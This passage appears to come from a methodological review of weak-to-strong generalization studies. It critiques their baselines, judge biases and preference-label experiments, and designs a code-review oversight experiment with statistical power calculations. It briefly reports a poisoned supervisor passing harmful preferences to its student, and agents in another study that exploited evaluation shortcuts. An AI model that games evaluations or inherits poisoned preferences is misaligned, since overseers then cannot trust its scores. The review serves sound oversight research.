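Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, had small models write long solutions to mathematics problems and trained larger models to imitate those solutions. The supervisors were Qwen2.5 models that had learned to reason step by step through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. No stronger model had taught them this, so they resemble the original experiment's supervisors, which were also trained on ground truth.

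The ceiling is the student's own model after the same kind of reinforcement learning. On the MATH-500 benchmark, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the student, the results were:

| | 0.5B supervisor | 1.5B supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 32.2% | 59.0% |
| Student before training | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| Student, all solutions | 52.0% | 71.2% |
| Student, only solutions with correct answers | 69.2% | 79.0% |
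| Ceiling | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| PGR, all solutions | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| PGR, only solutions with correct answers | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The 0.5B supervisor shows why PGR needs a no-supervisor baseline. Training on all of its solutions gave a respectable PGR of 0.41 but left the student 8.2 points worse than before training. Training only on the solutions with correct answers left the student 9 points better. Filtering with the answer key therefore improved the result by 17.2 points with this supervisor, compared with 7.8 points with the larger one.

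The paper's headline figure, that weak supervision recovers close to 94% of the gains from reinforcement learning, comes from solutions filtered with the answer key. Without the answer key, the same pair of models recovered 58%. The 58% figure is the relevant evidence about oversight, and it is still a good result because the student ended up well above both its supervisor and its own starting point.

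Yuan and colleagues also trained students only on solutions with wrong answers. With the 1.5B supervisor, this still raised the student's score from 60.2% to 70.2%. A long solution can contain many correct steps even if its answer is wrong, whereas yes/no labels that were all wrong would teach the student to give the opposite of the truth. In one example, the supervisor set out a sound method but miscalculated, and the student kept the method and corrected the arithmetic. The student's solution was 984 tokens long, up from 307 before training.

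The 1.5B supervisor seems to elicit a habit of working through problems at length more than it teaches the student which answers are right. The problem statement already gives the target, and the student supplies the mathematics. Training on ordinary solutions from a 32B model without the reasoning training raised the student to 67.2%, so 7 of the 11 points gained from the 1.5B supervisor might have come from training on almost any worked solutions. A fairer baseline would train the student on its own solutions, or prompt it to reason at length.

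Another reason to want that baseline is that this same model gained 21.4 points on this benchmark from the random rewards mentioned earlier, more than the 18.8 points of the best weak-to-strong result here. The two studies trained the model differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Here too, Qwen may have seen the problems in pretraining.

Larger model pairs add little evidence. A 14B supervisor scored 80.6% on MATH-500 and its 32B student scored 83.6%. The paper reports this as recovering 187.5% of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling, but that gap was only 1.6 points.

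The method is a convincing faster alternative to reinforcement learning wherever answers are known. Training the 7B student on the 1.5B supervisor's correct solutions was 25 times faster than reinforcement learning. The claim that weak supervisors can bring out strong reasoning without an answer key rests on the results of training on unfiltered solutions, which ranged from harmful to clearly helpful depending on the supervisor.

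### Verdicts

In the table, "untested" means that nobody compared the supervisor's errors with people's.

| Study | Ceiling well above supervisor? | Supervisor the only source of target information? | Task new to the student? | Human-like errors? | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, chess | Yes | Partly; the game record also prompts good moves | No | Untested | Weak labels help across small gaps and do poorly across large ones |
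| *Trust Functions* | Yes | No; correct moves train the filter | Unknown | Untested | A representative checked sample can make poor labels useful |
| Zhang and colleagues | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes, from real players | A model can outperform each person it imitates |
| Chen and colleagues, code | No supervisor | No; correct programs are the target | Unknown | Not applicable | An old checkpoint can improve ordinary finetuning |
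| *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* | Yes | No; the environment scores every attempt | Unknown | Untested | A small agent's scored attempts can train a larger agent |
| Yuan and colleagues, all solutions | Yes, except in the largest pairs | Partly; the problem states the target | Doubtful | Untested | Flawed solutions can bring out longer and better reasoning |
| Yuan and colleagues, correct solutions only | Yes, except in the largest pairs | No; an answer key selects the solutions | Doubtful | Untested | Small models can cheaply replace reinforcement learning where answers are known |

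## The tests applied to summaries, instruction following and dialogue

No engine, test suite or answer key can settle which of two summaries is better. Researchers who study weak supervision of open-ended writing therefore rely on a judge, usually a reward model that scores each answer or a stronger language model that compares two. When they say the student outperforms its supervisor, they mean that the judge rates the student's answers higher than the supervisor's. The strong ceiling is the rating the judge gives a model trained on better labels.

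Some researchers consider such tasks essential. Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025), in *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, object that earlier experiments used binary classification instead of practical tasks, and they report weak-to-strong gains in all three areas. Practical tasks are closer to what overseers will face, but when a task has no known right answers, the results are only as reliable as the judgments used to score them.

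### What can mislead a judge

Model judges favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues tested this with nine judges and 39 other models on 8,707 difficult questions. The models answered in their own words, and a judge without access to the correct answer decided whether each response was right. The researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its answers matched the judge's.

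Qwen2.5-72B, acting as a judge, accepted 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family, but only 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple choice (51% to 41%). Across all judges, the correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the score it received averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains some of this, since accurate models tend to resemble accurate judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for it. A student that learns from a model related to the judge might therefore score higher just by becoming more like the judge.

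Length can also make a student appear to improve. Suppose a judge picks the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, and training makes the student's answer the longer one in 90% of comparisons. The student's win rate is then 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4, or 58%, although its answers are no better than before.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, give an example that shows the risk. Their student model had to summarize a Reddit post of about 60 words. After preference training, its "summary" was about as long as the post, addressed the post's author directly and ended by asking for suggestions. Before the training, the same model had written a better summary that was a third shorter. The reward model still gave the longer text a score of 5.3, and the paper presents it as an example of improved alignment.

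Reward models may also penalize a style that people want. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, quote a user who asks which vegetables are healthiest. The human annotator preferred a reply that asked what the user meant, but the reward model gave that reply 3.25 and a direct answer 6.82. Afzali and colleagues report a similar case, in which a short answer got 15.4 and a string of questions got −7.9. Two examples don't establish a consistent bias, but if there is one, a student trained on human labels could score worse because it learned what people wanted.

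Two judges can disagree about whether training helped. Afzali and colleagues compared a 13-billion-parameter student with its earlier version on dialogue. The reward model preferred the trained student in 62.8% of cases, but GPT-4 preferred it in only 33.5%. The prompt they print for GPT-4 suggests that GPT-4 may have compared the student's replies with the dataset's preferred replies instead, which could explain part of the difference.

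The opponent also affects the score. In two of the three summarization examples that Afzali and colleagues print, the earlier version repeated its instructions instead of writing a summary, and in one of those it also repeated the entire post. A student can beat such an opponent without summarizing well.

### Demonstrations and preferences

A weak supervisor can write demonstrations for the student or rank existing answers. With demonstrations, the student is trained to reproduce the supervisor's own answers. If the student is the better writer, every demonstration is worse than what it could write itself, so it has to learn what the supervisor was trying to do without also learning to write as badly.

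With preferences, the supervisor compares two finished answers and doesn't need to be able to write either. A preference label conveys at most one bit, while a 200-word demonstration conveys far more, including the supervisor's mistakes. But the supervisor may not understand the answers it is ranking. Someone who can't follow two legal arguments may choose the one that sounds more confident, and the student will then learn to sound confident.

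Whether a preference experiment is a valid analogue depends partly on who wrote the answers. The overseers of a superhuman AI will have only answers written by that AI or by less capable parties. If a model more capable than the student wrote the answers in an experiment, the student can learn from their quality almost regardless of the labels. Researchers also usually finetune the student on the preferred answers before preference training, which turns those answers into demonstrations.

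Studies in this area often use three public datasets. HH-RLHF contains pairs of replies by language models, and crowd workers chose the more helpful or more harmless reply in each pair. UltraFeedback contains answers by both open and proprietary models. TL;DR contains Reddit posts with summaries, some written by people.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) uses a third kind of signal, in which the weak model comments on the strong model's answers. A frozen copy of the strong model reads the comments, and the student trains to match that copy without seeing the comments itself. This avoids the problem of authorship, because no stronger party writes anything.

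### Preference labels from very small models

Afzali and colleagues and Tao and Li use nearly the same design:

1. People label part of a preference dataset, often 30% of it.
2. A small model, such as OPT-125M with 125 million parameters, trains on those labels and then labels the remaining pairs.
3. The researchers finetune a larger student on the answers the small model preferred.
4. They train the student on the pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model.

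Afzali and colleagues add a weight for the supervisor's confidence:

$$L = -C\,\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{p(y^+)}{p_0(y^+)} - \log\frac{p(y^-)}{p_0(y^-)}\right]\right), \qquad C = 2q - 1$$

y⁺ is the answer the supervisor prefers, and y⁻ is the other one. p is the student's probability for an answer, and p₀ is that probability before step 4. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. Training lowers L by making y⁺ more likely relative to y⁻ than it was at the start. The pair's weight C is 0.2 if the supervisor gives its choice a probability q of 0.6, and 0.9 if q is 0.95.

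The main tests used OPT-13B and Qwen2.5-14B as students, with supervisors of 125 million and 500 million parameters. Public reward models compared each trained student with its version from step 3. Averaged over three datasets and three versions of preference training, they rated the trained student higher in 65.8% of cases with the datasets' original labels, 69.1% with weighted weak labels, and 65.7% with Tao and Li's method, which has no weights.

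Afzali and colleagues conclude that weak supervision can be more effective than human annotation. But only the weakly supervised students had the benefit of the confidence weights. The paper also lists UltraFeedback's original labels as human, but they came from GPT-4. And the students faced different opponents, because each kind of label produced its own version in step 3. A direct comparison partly addresses the difference in opponents. With Qwen2.5-7B as the student, the judge preferred the weakly supervised model to the one trained on human labels more than half the time on all four datasets.

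It is less clear that the labels contributed much to the result. Under Tao and Li's method, the 500-million-parameter supervisor agreed with people on just 52.6% of the HH-RLHF pairs, which is close to chance. The 14-billion-parameter student trained this way still scored 81.4%, compared with 78.8% with human labels. If their errors were independent, roughly 50,000 labels of that accuracy could have been enough to identify the right concept. But the student could also have learned mostly from the answers themselves. Training another student on random labels would help distinguish these explanations.

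Tao and Li's own results raise the same doubt. In their main test, OPT-125M labelled HH-RLHF pairs for OPT-1.3B, and another reward model scored the student's replies. Training on all the weak labels raised the average score by 2.61 over the untuned student. Training only on pairs where the weak label contradicted the human one raised it by 1.79, which is 69% of that gain. Finetuning on almost any assistant's replies would improve a model not yet trained as an assistant, and the 1.79 gain includes that improvement.

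Another reason is that the contradicted labels were often reasonable. The supervisor agreed with people on 60.6% of pairs, and on these the chosen reply scored 2.27 higher than the rejected one. On the remaining 39.4%, the reply people chose scored only 0.36 higher. The average advantage of the chosen reply was therefore

$$\text{human labels: } 0.606 \times 2.27 + 0.394 \times 0.36 \approx 1.52$$

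$$\text{weak labels: } 0.606 \times 2.27 - 0.394 \times 0.36 \approx 1.23$$

The weak labels kept 81% of the advantage because the supervisor mostly disagreed with people when the two replies were about equally good. This also helps explain why Tao and Li report parity with human labels while Burns and colleagues found poor results in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues counted every misranked pair equally, while an average score depends mostly on pairs with a large difference. Tao and Li reasonably argue that accuracy on noisy human preferences is a questionable measure, but their alternative depends on the reward model being right about which differences are large. GPT-4's verdicts were also near 50%, but 100 prompts per comparison are too few to rule out a difference of several points.

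It isn't clear that the supervisors in these experiments are weak judges, although they are weak writers. Afzali and colleagues found that agreement with human labels rose only from 62.5% to 65.7% as the supervisor grew from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Tao and Li got similar students from OPT-125M, OPT-1.3B, Llama 3 8B and GPT-4 as supervisors, although they only prompted GPT-4 and trained the others. If a much more capable supervisor barely improves the results, the student has hardly any gap to close.

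These tests also use human labels in an unusual way, both as the ground truth the small model learns from and as the standard it is supposed to beat. Like the chess models trained on many players' games, the small model can average out individual annotators' mistakes, so it might well be more consistent than any one of them, but it can't average out the mistakes they share.

Afzali and colleagues provide some evidence that students inherit their supervisor's biases. The student's helpfulness score was 60.5% when 80% of the supervisor's training labels concerned harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, 63.6% when the mixture was even, and 67.1% when the proportions were reversed. They also poisoned part of the supervisor's data with labels that favoured harmful replies. Raising the poisoned share from 5% to 20% lowered the student's harmlessness score from 69.3% to 65.1%. Both experiments support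 the claim that a small model can make preference labelling cheaper, but they don't show that a supervisor can direct a student whose answers it can't judge.

### Demonstrations in a pirate's voice

In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) designed a task that separates what the supervisor should pass on from what it shouldn't. Small models, including Falcon-7B and Llama 2 7B, answered questions in the style of a pirate, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini trained on their answers. Nobody told these students to talk like pirates during training or testing, so the style could only have come from the weak demonstrations.

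The demonstrations also contained errors. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in fluent pirate speech that it was John Wayne, but the actor was Paul Newman. After plain finetuning on Falcon's answers, GPT-3.5 adopted the style but lost some of its competence. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", it said in pirate speech that it would provide some but didn't list any.

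The paper's theory explains the trade-off with a linear model. Let B_w be the supervisor's squared bias, B_s the squared bias of the original strong model, and η the strength with which training holds the student near its starting point. Then

$$\text{student's error} \ge \left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 B_w + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 B_s$$

In the pirate task, the supervisor's bias corresponds to its wrong facts, and the strong model's bias corresponds to its ordinary voice. Plain finetuning only produces a model somewhere between these two flawed ones, so if both biases are 1, the error can't fall below 0.5 for any η, however many demonstrations there are.

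Somerstep and colleagues avoid this by having the strong model write new demonstrations. They put several of the weak answers into its prompt, ask it another question from the training set, and finetune the student on what it writes. The untuned model can infer the style from the examples while using its own knowledge for the facts. GPT-4o scored content and style separately from 1 to 10. With Llama 2 as the supervisor and GPT-4o-mini as the student, the scores on 100 questions from TruthfulQA were:

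| Method | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| New demonstrations by the strong model | 7.33 | 7.99 |
| Bootstrapping through GPT-3.5 | 3.79 | 8.42 |
| Training on both models' answers | 7.92 | 2.38 |

The researchers couldn't apply the confidence loss to OpenAI's models, so they trained on both models' answers instead. A single overall score would have hidden most of this pattern. GPT-4o may favour answers that another GPT model wrote, which would help the first method, but that preference is unlikely to explain a drop in content as large as the one under bootstrapping.

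This experiment meets the requirement on target information better than the preference studies do, but its target is very easy. The students could already imitate pirate speech, which is obvious in every sentence and doesn't depend on whether the facts are right. An overseer who wants honest answers can't separate style from content in this way. Demonstrations of honesty that include people's mistaken beliefs could produce the human simulator described earlier.

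### When a generator trains against the supervisor's judgements

Burns and colleagues measured how accurately their students ranked pairs of responses, but didn't train a generator against the resulting reward models. In RLHF, that training changes which responses the reward model has to score. The generator keeps moving towards answers with high scores, including those that score highly only because of the reward model's errors.

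Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one kind of bad answer, such as a confident falsehood, and 1% of a generator's answers are of this kind. Only about 2% of random pairs include one, so the flaw barely affects accuracy on a fixed test. But if the generator writes 100 answers and the reward model picks the best, the chance that at least one is of this kind is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

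In this example, 63% of the selected answers would be bad. Reinforcement learning can do more damage because it also makes the overrated answers more common.

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, which tests reward models on preferences unlike their training data, includes a mild version of this step. Its reward models chose the best of four answers, and the paper's method improved the choices. With only four answers, the chance in the example falls to 4%, so this success is weak evidence about full training. The paper leaves reinforcement learning to future work. In its tests, weak labels accounted for only 0.23 points of the best method's 5.45-point shortfall on unfamiliar preferences, which suggests that a reward model trained on perfect labels would have much the same trouble when a generator produces unfamiliar answers.

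Afzali and colleagues did let the student's answers change during training. In this "online" version, Qwen2.5-3B writes two new answers to a prompt, the weak supervisor ranks them, the student trains on the result, and the cycle repeats. The judge's preference for the trained student over its starting version was:

| Source of the rankings | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Separate reward model | 85.3% | 66.9% |
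| Weak supervisor with confidence weights | 55.1% | 46.2% |
| Weak supervisor, Tao and Li's method | 56.3% | 44.1% |

On TL;DR, the judge preferred the weakly supervised students less often than their starting version. The separate reward model also had only about half a billion parameters, so the supervisor's size can't explain the failure. Afzali and colleagues attribute it to the supervisor's training data, which contained other models' answers that were unlike the student's new ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, which includes tests on preferences in text generation, likewise found that weak supervision is much less effective on unfamiliar data.

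For the same student with a fixed set of pairs, the paper reports 73.3% and 62.7% in one place and 61.3% and 56.6% in another. The lower figures are identical to the paper's results for OPT-13B, so they may be a copying error. Both sets of figures are better than the online results with weak supervision.

This is the more realistic test, because the student writes the answers without help from any other model's work. It is also the test on which the weak supervisor did badly. Afzali and colleagues suggest updating the supervisor as the student changes. Real overseers could do that by labelling new answers, but only as long as they could tell which ones were better.

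### An assistant trained without human preference labels

The largest test of training against a reward model is in the ICM paper, in which a model labels data without a supervisor. Wen and colleagues started with 5,000 pairs of responses and an instruction to choose the more helpful, harmless and honest response in each pair. The pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the pairs using a variant of ICM that splits the data into parts, trains the model on all but one part and has it relabel the part left out. Wen and colleagues then finetuned one reward model on these labels and another on human labels of the quality Anthropic uses in production.

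The researchers then used each reward model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, through 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and instruction following. They gave both assistants the prompts from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, and scored the responses with a production reward model based on Claude 4 Opus. The two assistants scored about the same on average, but the unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. It also learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat.

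The result shows that a reward model trained on a model's own labels can undergo substantial optimization without an obvious collapse in scores from another reward model. Accuracy on a fixed test could not have shown this, and would have predicted a different outcome. On RewardBench's own pairs, the reward model trained on human labels was more accurate on average, and did much better on two difficult sets where most of the others were close to chance.

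One explanation is that those difficult cases seldom matter for the answers an assistant writes. Another is that the Opus reward model can't detect the difference in quality either. The scores don't show which explanation is right, and they wouldn't reveal any fault, in either assistant, that the Opus model fails to penalize.

The comparison could also be biased in either direction. Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus probably rate helpfulness similarly, which would favour the unsupervised assistant. If Anthropic trained the Opus reward model on human labels similar to those used for the other assistant, that would favour the other assistant. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which effect is larger. Ratings by people who didn't know which assistant wrote each reply would provide a separate check, at least on questions where people can recognize a good answer.

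The results also don't show that human labels are unnecessary. Both reward models were trained on only 5,000 pairs, and the one using human labels might outperform the other with more. In the same experiments with Claude 4 Sonnet, the unsupervised reward model trained on 5,000 pairs beat one trained on 512 human labels by 6%, but did worse than one trained on 5,000 human labels. Wen and colleagues expect that people will still have to write the principles a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended.

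The experiment has no weak supervisor, so it can't show that weak supervision works. It would be a demanding no-supervisor baseline for a study that has a weak supervisor.

### Verdicts

The studies run from newest to oldest, and "untested" means the same as in the previous table of verdicts.

| Study | Measure of success | Ceiling well above supervisor? | Supervisor the only source of target information? | Task new to the student? | Human-like errors? | Claim it supports |
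|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* | Held-out preference labels | Sometimes by less than a tenth of a point | Doubtful; the students were already tuned as assistants | No | Untested | Success on familiar preferences may not carry over to others |
| Afzali and colleagues, fixed pairs | Reward models and GPT-4 | Not shown | No; other models' answers also teach the student | No | Partly; the supervisor learned from crowd workers | Small models can make preference labelling cheaper |
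| Afzali and colleagues, online | Reward models | Yes, judging by the separate reward model | Mostly; the student writes the answers it trains on | No | Partly, as above | A weak supervisor can fail once the student's answers change |
| Wen and colleagues, assistant | Claude 4 Opus reward model | No supervisor | No supervisor; an instruction states the target | No | Not applicable | Unsupervised labels can train an assistant that a related reward model rates as highly as one trained on human labels |
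| Somerstep and colleagues | GPT-4o, with separate scores for content and style | Yes, on content | Yes | No | Untested | Weak demonstrations can convey a familiar style at little cost in accuracy |
| Tao and Li | Reward model and GPT-4 | No; larger supervisors did about as well | No; other models' answers also teach the student | No | Partly; the supervisor learned from crowd workers | A small model's labels can replace many human ones on ordinary dialogue |

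## Designing an experiment that meets the requirements

No study in either table of verdicts meets every requirement, but an experiment on code review could come closer. A model would read a proposed change to a program and write a comment of at most 60 words naming the change's most serious defect. The task is generative, but researchers can check the answers against software projects' records of defects they later fixed.

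### From the claim to the data

The design starts with the claim, because the claim determines which runs are necessary. In this example, the claim is that training a strong model on a weaker reviewer's comments makes it find more real defects than it would without them. Because this claim is about the effect of supervision, the no-supervisor baselines matter more than PGR.

For ground truth, the researchers collect code changes with a defect that developers later fixed, each with a test that fails on the defective code and passes on the repaired code. The fixes must be newer than the strong model's pretraining data. A judge model compares each comment with the fix and decides whether the comment names the defect that was fixed. To limit judge bias, the judge comes from a different model family than the supervisor and student, and people check a few hundred of its verdicts. The judge will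 mark a comment wrong if the comment names a different real defect, which lowers every model's score, including the ceiling model's.

Wen and colleagues used sensible criteria to choose the models for their study with nine agents: a substantial performance gap between the two models, a small model that did better than chance, and finetuning runs that took less than two hours. In this experiment, the supervisor trains on defects that human reviewers caught, because people have reliable answers only for cases that somebody understood. The student trains on the supervisor's comments about other changes, including some whose defects the reviewers missed.

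The researchers should report test scores for caught and missed defects separately, because an average over all code changes could hide poor performance on the missed ones. When Burns and colleagues finetuned chess models on correct moves for easy puzzles, the models beat the prompted baseline on the whole test set, but did the same or slightly worse on the hard puzzles.

| Set | Changes | Comments | Use |
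|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor training | 10,000 | Correct | Training the small model |
| Student training | 10,000 | Supervisor's | Training the student |
| Validation | 1,000 | Supervisor's | Deciding when to stop training |
| Test | 4,000 | Correct | Scoring every run |

EleutherAI divided its data in the same four ways. All changes from one software project should go into the same set, so that a model can't score well by memorizing the project's conventions.

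### The runs

| Run | What the model gets | What the run helps to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | Correct comments on its own training set | That the student merely matched its supervisor |
| Student | The supervisor's comments | |
| Strong ceiling | Correct comments on the student's training set | That the strong model had no room to improve |
| Prompted strong model | Instructions only | That the strong model could already do as well |
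| Own comments | Comments by the prompted strong model | That training on any reasonable comments would have helped as much |
| Shuffled comments | The supervisor's comments, each attached to the wrong change | That the student learned only what a comment looks like |
| Arbitrary target | Comments that follow an unstated convention | That the training can't convey a target |
| Easily copied errors | Comments with as many errors as the supervisor's, in an obvious pattern | That success depends on errors the student can't predict |

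For their prompted model, Wen and colleagues used a highly optimized prompt that Anthropic had already developed for its pretrained models. This design needs a prompt of similar quality.

Training the student on shuffled comments is mainly informative when the student scores high. A comment about the wrong change may teach the student to ignore the code, so a low score could reflect damage from the shuffling and wouldn't prove that the supervisor's knowledge had helped. Comparing against the strong model trained on its own comments is fairer, because those comments at least fit the code.

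The researchers adapt the arbitrary target from the test with poems about the sun. They merge pairs of changes so that each merged change has two known defects in different files, then train a supervisor to report the defect in the file whose name comes later in the alphabet. No prompt mentions this convention. A strong model that finds both defects would report the right one about half the time by chance, so if the student does so clearly more often, it learned the convention from the supervisor.

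Suppose the supervisor is right about 60% of the changes. To create easily copied errors, the researchers first remove any change where the first function in the file is at fault. They then give the remaining changes correct comments, except for the longest 40%, which get a comment blaming the first function. These labels are as accurate as the supervisor's, but a student could learn the pattern of errors very quickly.

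The researchers could also use project records to do a run with human errors. Reviewers who missed a defect often objected to something else. The researchers could train a student on the reviewers' actual comments, choosing a set of changes in which the reviewers had caught the defect 60% of the time.

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) suggests one more comparison, with a strong model trained directly on the correct labels used to train the supervisor. Its outperforming ratio divides that model's excess error by the student's. If a perfect score is possible, and the directly trained model gets 30% of the items wrong while the student gets 26% wrong, the ratio is 30/26, or about 1.15. A ratio below 1 means it would have been better to train the strong model directly on the correct labels. The comparison matters to a company that has a few correct labels, but less where those labels stand for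 knowledge in a human overseer's head.

### How many test items

Suppose the student finds 74% of the defects and the prompted model 72%. If each model reviews its own 1,000 independent changes, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.74 \times 0.26 + 0.72 \times 0.28}{1000}} \approx 0.020$$

The measured advantage of 2 points is one standard error, so it could easily be noise. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items, so with about 4,000 per model, a 2-point advantage would be two standard errors.

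Even this is a gamble. If the true difference is 2 points, about half of all such experiments will measure less than that and fall short of significance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for planning. To detect a difference δ in 80% of experiments, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of items is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, v}{\delta^2}$$

where v is the variance of the difference on a single item. With separate items v is 0.394, the sum in the numerator above, and n is about 7,700 per model.

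Giving both models the same changes reduces v, because some changes are easy for both and others are hard for both. If only the student is right on a share b of the items and only the prompted model on a share c, then

$$v = b + c - (b - c)^2$$

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that v is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the models' accuracy. At 73% accuracy, v is about 0.197 and n is about 3,900, so a shared test set of 4,000 changes is about right. The student and the prompted model are versions of the same network, so they might disagree less than most pairs. If b is 6% and c is 4%, about 2,000 changes are enough.

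Having each model write several comments per change and averaging their scores can reduce noise further. Wang found that randomness in the models' answers typically adds more noise to a paired comparison than the choice of questions does. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, the smallest significant difference was 11 points with an unpaired comparison, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

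Other sources of error can make 4,000 too few. Changes from the same project resemble each other, so each adds less information than an unrelated one would. Miller reports that on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, allowing for this tripled the standard error. If every project supplies m changes and the differences in score within a project have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of items is

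$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 20 changes per project and a correlation of 0.05, 4,000 changes carry as much information as about 2,050 unrelated ones, so it is better to take a few changes from each of many projects.

Adding more items doesn't reduce errors that come from the choice of judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that standard errors that ignored variation between judge models and prompts were 53% to 70% too small, so the true standard errors were about 2.1 to 3.3 times as large. Messing studied safety and political ideology, and judges that can see the fix would probably vary less. Still, the researchers should score a sample with several judges and prompt wordings.

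Random variation between training runs also adds error. If the student's score has a standard deviation of 1 point across runs, the average of three runs has a standard error of 0.58 points. Combining this with the 0.70 points from the test set gives a total standard error of 0.91 points, so a 2-point advantage is only 2.2 standard errors.

The researchers also need to choose their comparisons in advance. The claim here depends on comparing the student with each of four others: the supervisor, the prompted model, the model trained on its own comments, and the model trained on shuffled comments. Holm's correction for multiple comparisons tests the smallest of the four p-values against 0.05/4, the next against 0.05/3, and so on, stopping at the first that isn't significant. Chandrahas (2026) applied the correction in *evalci* to published scores for nine models on 14,042 exam questions. After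 correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. Those three gaps were all 1.3 points or less.

### The error in PGR

PGR has a larger error than the scores it comes from, because it divides by the gap between supervisor and ceiling. If the three scores have independent errors of the same size σ, then approximately

$$\text{error in PGR} = \frac{\sigma}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}\sqrt{1 + (1-\text{PGR})^2 + \text{PGR}^2}$$

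The square root is between 1.22 and 1.41 for any PGR from 0 to 1, so the gap matters most. For a PGR of 0.70, with σ at 1.4 points for 1,000 items and 0.7 for 4,000, one standard error is:

| Gap between supervisor and ceiling | 1,000 items | 4,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 10 points | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| 5 points | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 2 points | 0.88 | 0.44 |

With a 2-point gap and 1,000 items, a PGR of 0.70 is compatible with anything from a harmful method to a perfect one. The measured gap could even be zero or negative, in which case the formula fails. Testing every model on the same items usually reduces the error. To measure the reduction, researchers can resample the test items with replacement thousands of times and recalculate PGR each time. A sensible rule is to report PGR only when the gap is at least 10 points.

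### Keeping the ground truth out of tuning

Choosing between methods by their test scores can make the winner look better than it is. Suppose a team tries 20 equally good variants on the same 1,000 changes. The best of 20 random draws is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, which is nearly 2 points if v follows Wang's rule.

The team should therefore develop its method on other data. It could use Python projects and a smaller pair of models, then fix every setting before running the experiment on Go projects. While training the Go models, it may use the supervisor's comments in the validation set to decide when to stop early, but not the correct comments.

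Somebody outside the team should hold the correct comments for the test set and score each trained model once. If the team needs more evaluations, it should agree on a number beforehand and publish it. The limit has to be strict, since caps in the study with nine agents worked only at around ten submissions. Rounding reported scores to the nearest half point also helps, because one test item is worth 0.025 points, so changing a single answer would rarely reveal whether it was right.

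The final check needs a new dataset built differently, because agents in that study found shortcuts that also worked on test sets built like the training data. Engineers could plant defects by hand in private code and mix in changes with no defect. Every change in the main test has a defect, so that test can't measure false alarms. Canavan and colleagues likewise recommend test data that poses the same difficulties as the intended use. The new set must also be large, because with 1,000 shared items it would reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more.

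A method meant for wider use should also work on other models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* tested its best methods on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one used for development and in simulated multi-turn conversations.

### What each pattern of results permits

In this table, two scores are "equal" only if the whole 95% confidence interval for their difference lies within a margin the team set beforehand, such as 2 points either way. With 4,000 shared items, the interval extends about 1.4 points on each side of the measured difference, so that difference has to be under 0.6 points. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a small test set can produce that result even when the scores really differ.

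| Result | Claim it permits |
|---|---|
| Ceiling close to the supervisor | None about weak supervision |
| Student no better than the supervisor, ceiling far above | This training method failed with this supervisor |
| Student above the supervisor but below the prompted model | Training on the comments made the strong model worse, whatever the PGR |
| Student above the supervisor and equal to the prompted model | Elicitation, not supervision: the strong model didn't need the comments |
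| Student above the prompted model and equal to the model trained on its own comments | Training on comments helps, but the supervisor adds nothing |
| Student equal to the model trained on shuffled comments | The student needed only the form of the comments |
| Student above the supervisor and all three of these baselines | The content of the supervisor's comments improved the strong model |
| The same, and a student learns the filename convention | The training can also convey a target the model couldn't guess |
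| The same, but the gain disappears with easily copied errors | The gain depends on the kind of errors the supervisor makes |
| The same, but the gain disappears on the new dataset | The gain holds only for data like the original |

If the student beats all the baselines, it may have learned from the comments which defects to look for, or it may have learned facts about code that it lacked. The claim in this design holds under either explanation. A claim about elicitation alone would require separating the two, as Goel and colleagues tried to do.

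If a student fails, the team should examine its features before blaming weak supervision. Burns and colleagues trained linear readouts on correct labels, and these scored 72% on the original strong model's features but 78% on the features of a model already finetuned on weak labels. The readouts also did noticeably better than the students' own answers. Weak training had made the right answers easier to extract, even though the students didn't always give them. The team could run the same test on a yes/no version of the review task, which would ask whether a given function contains the defect.

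### Which runs to drop

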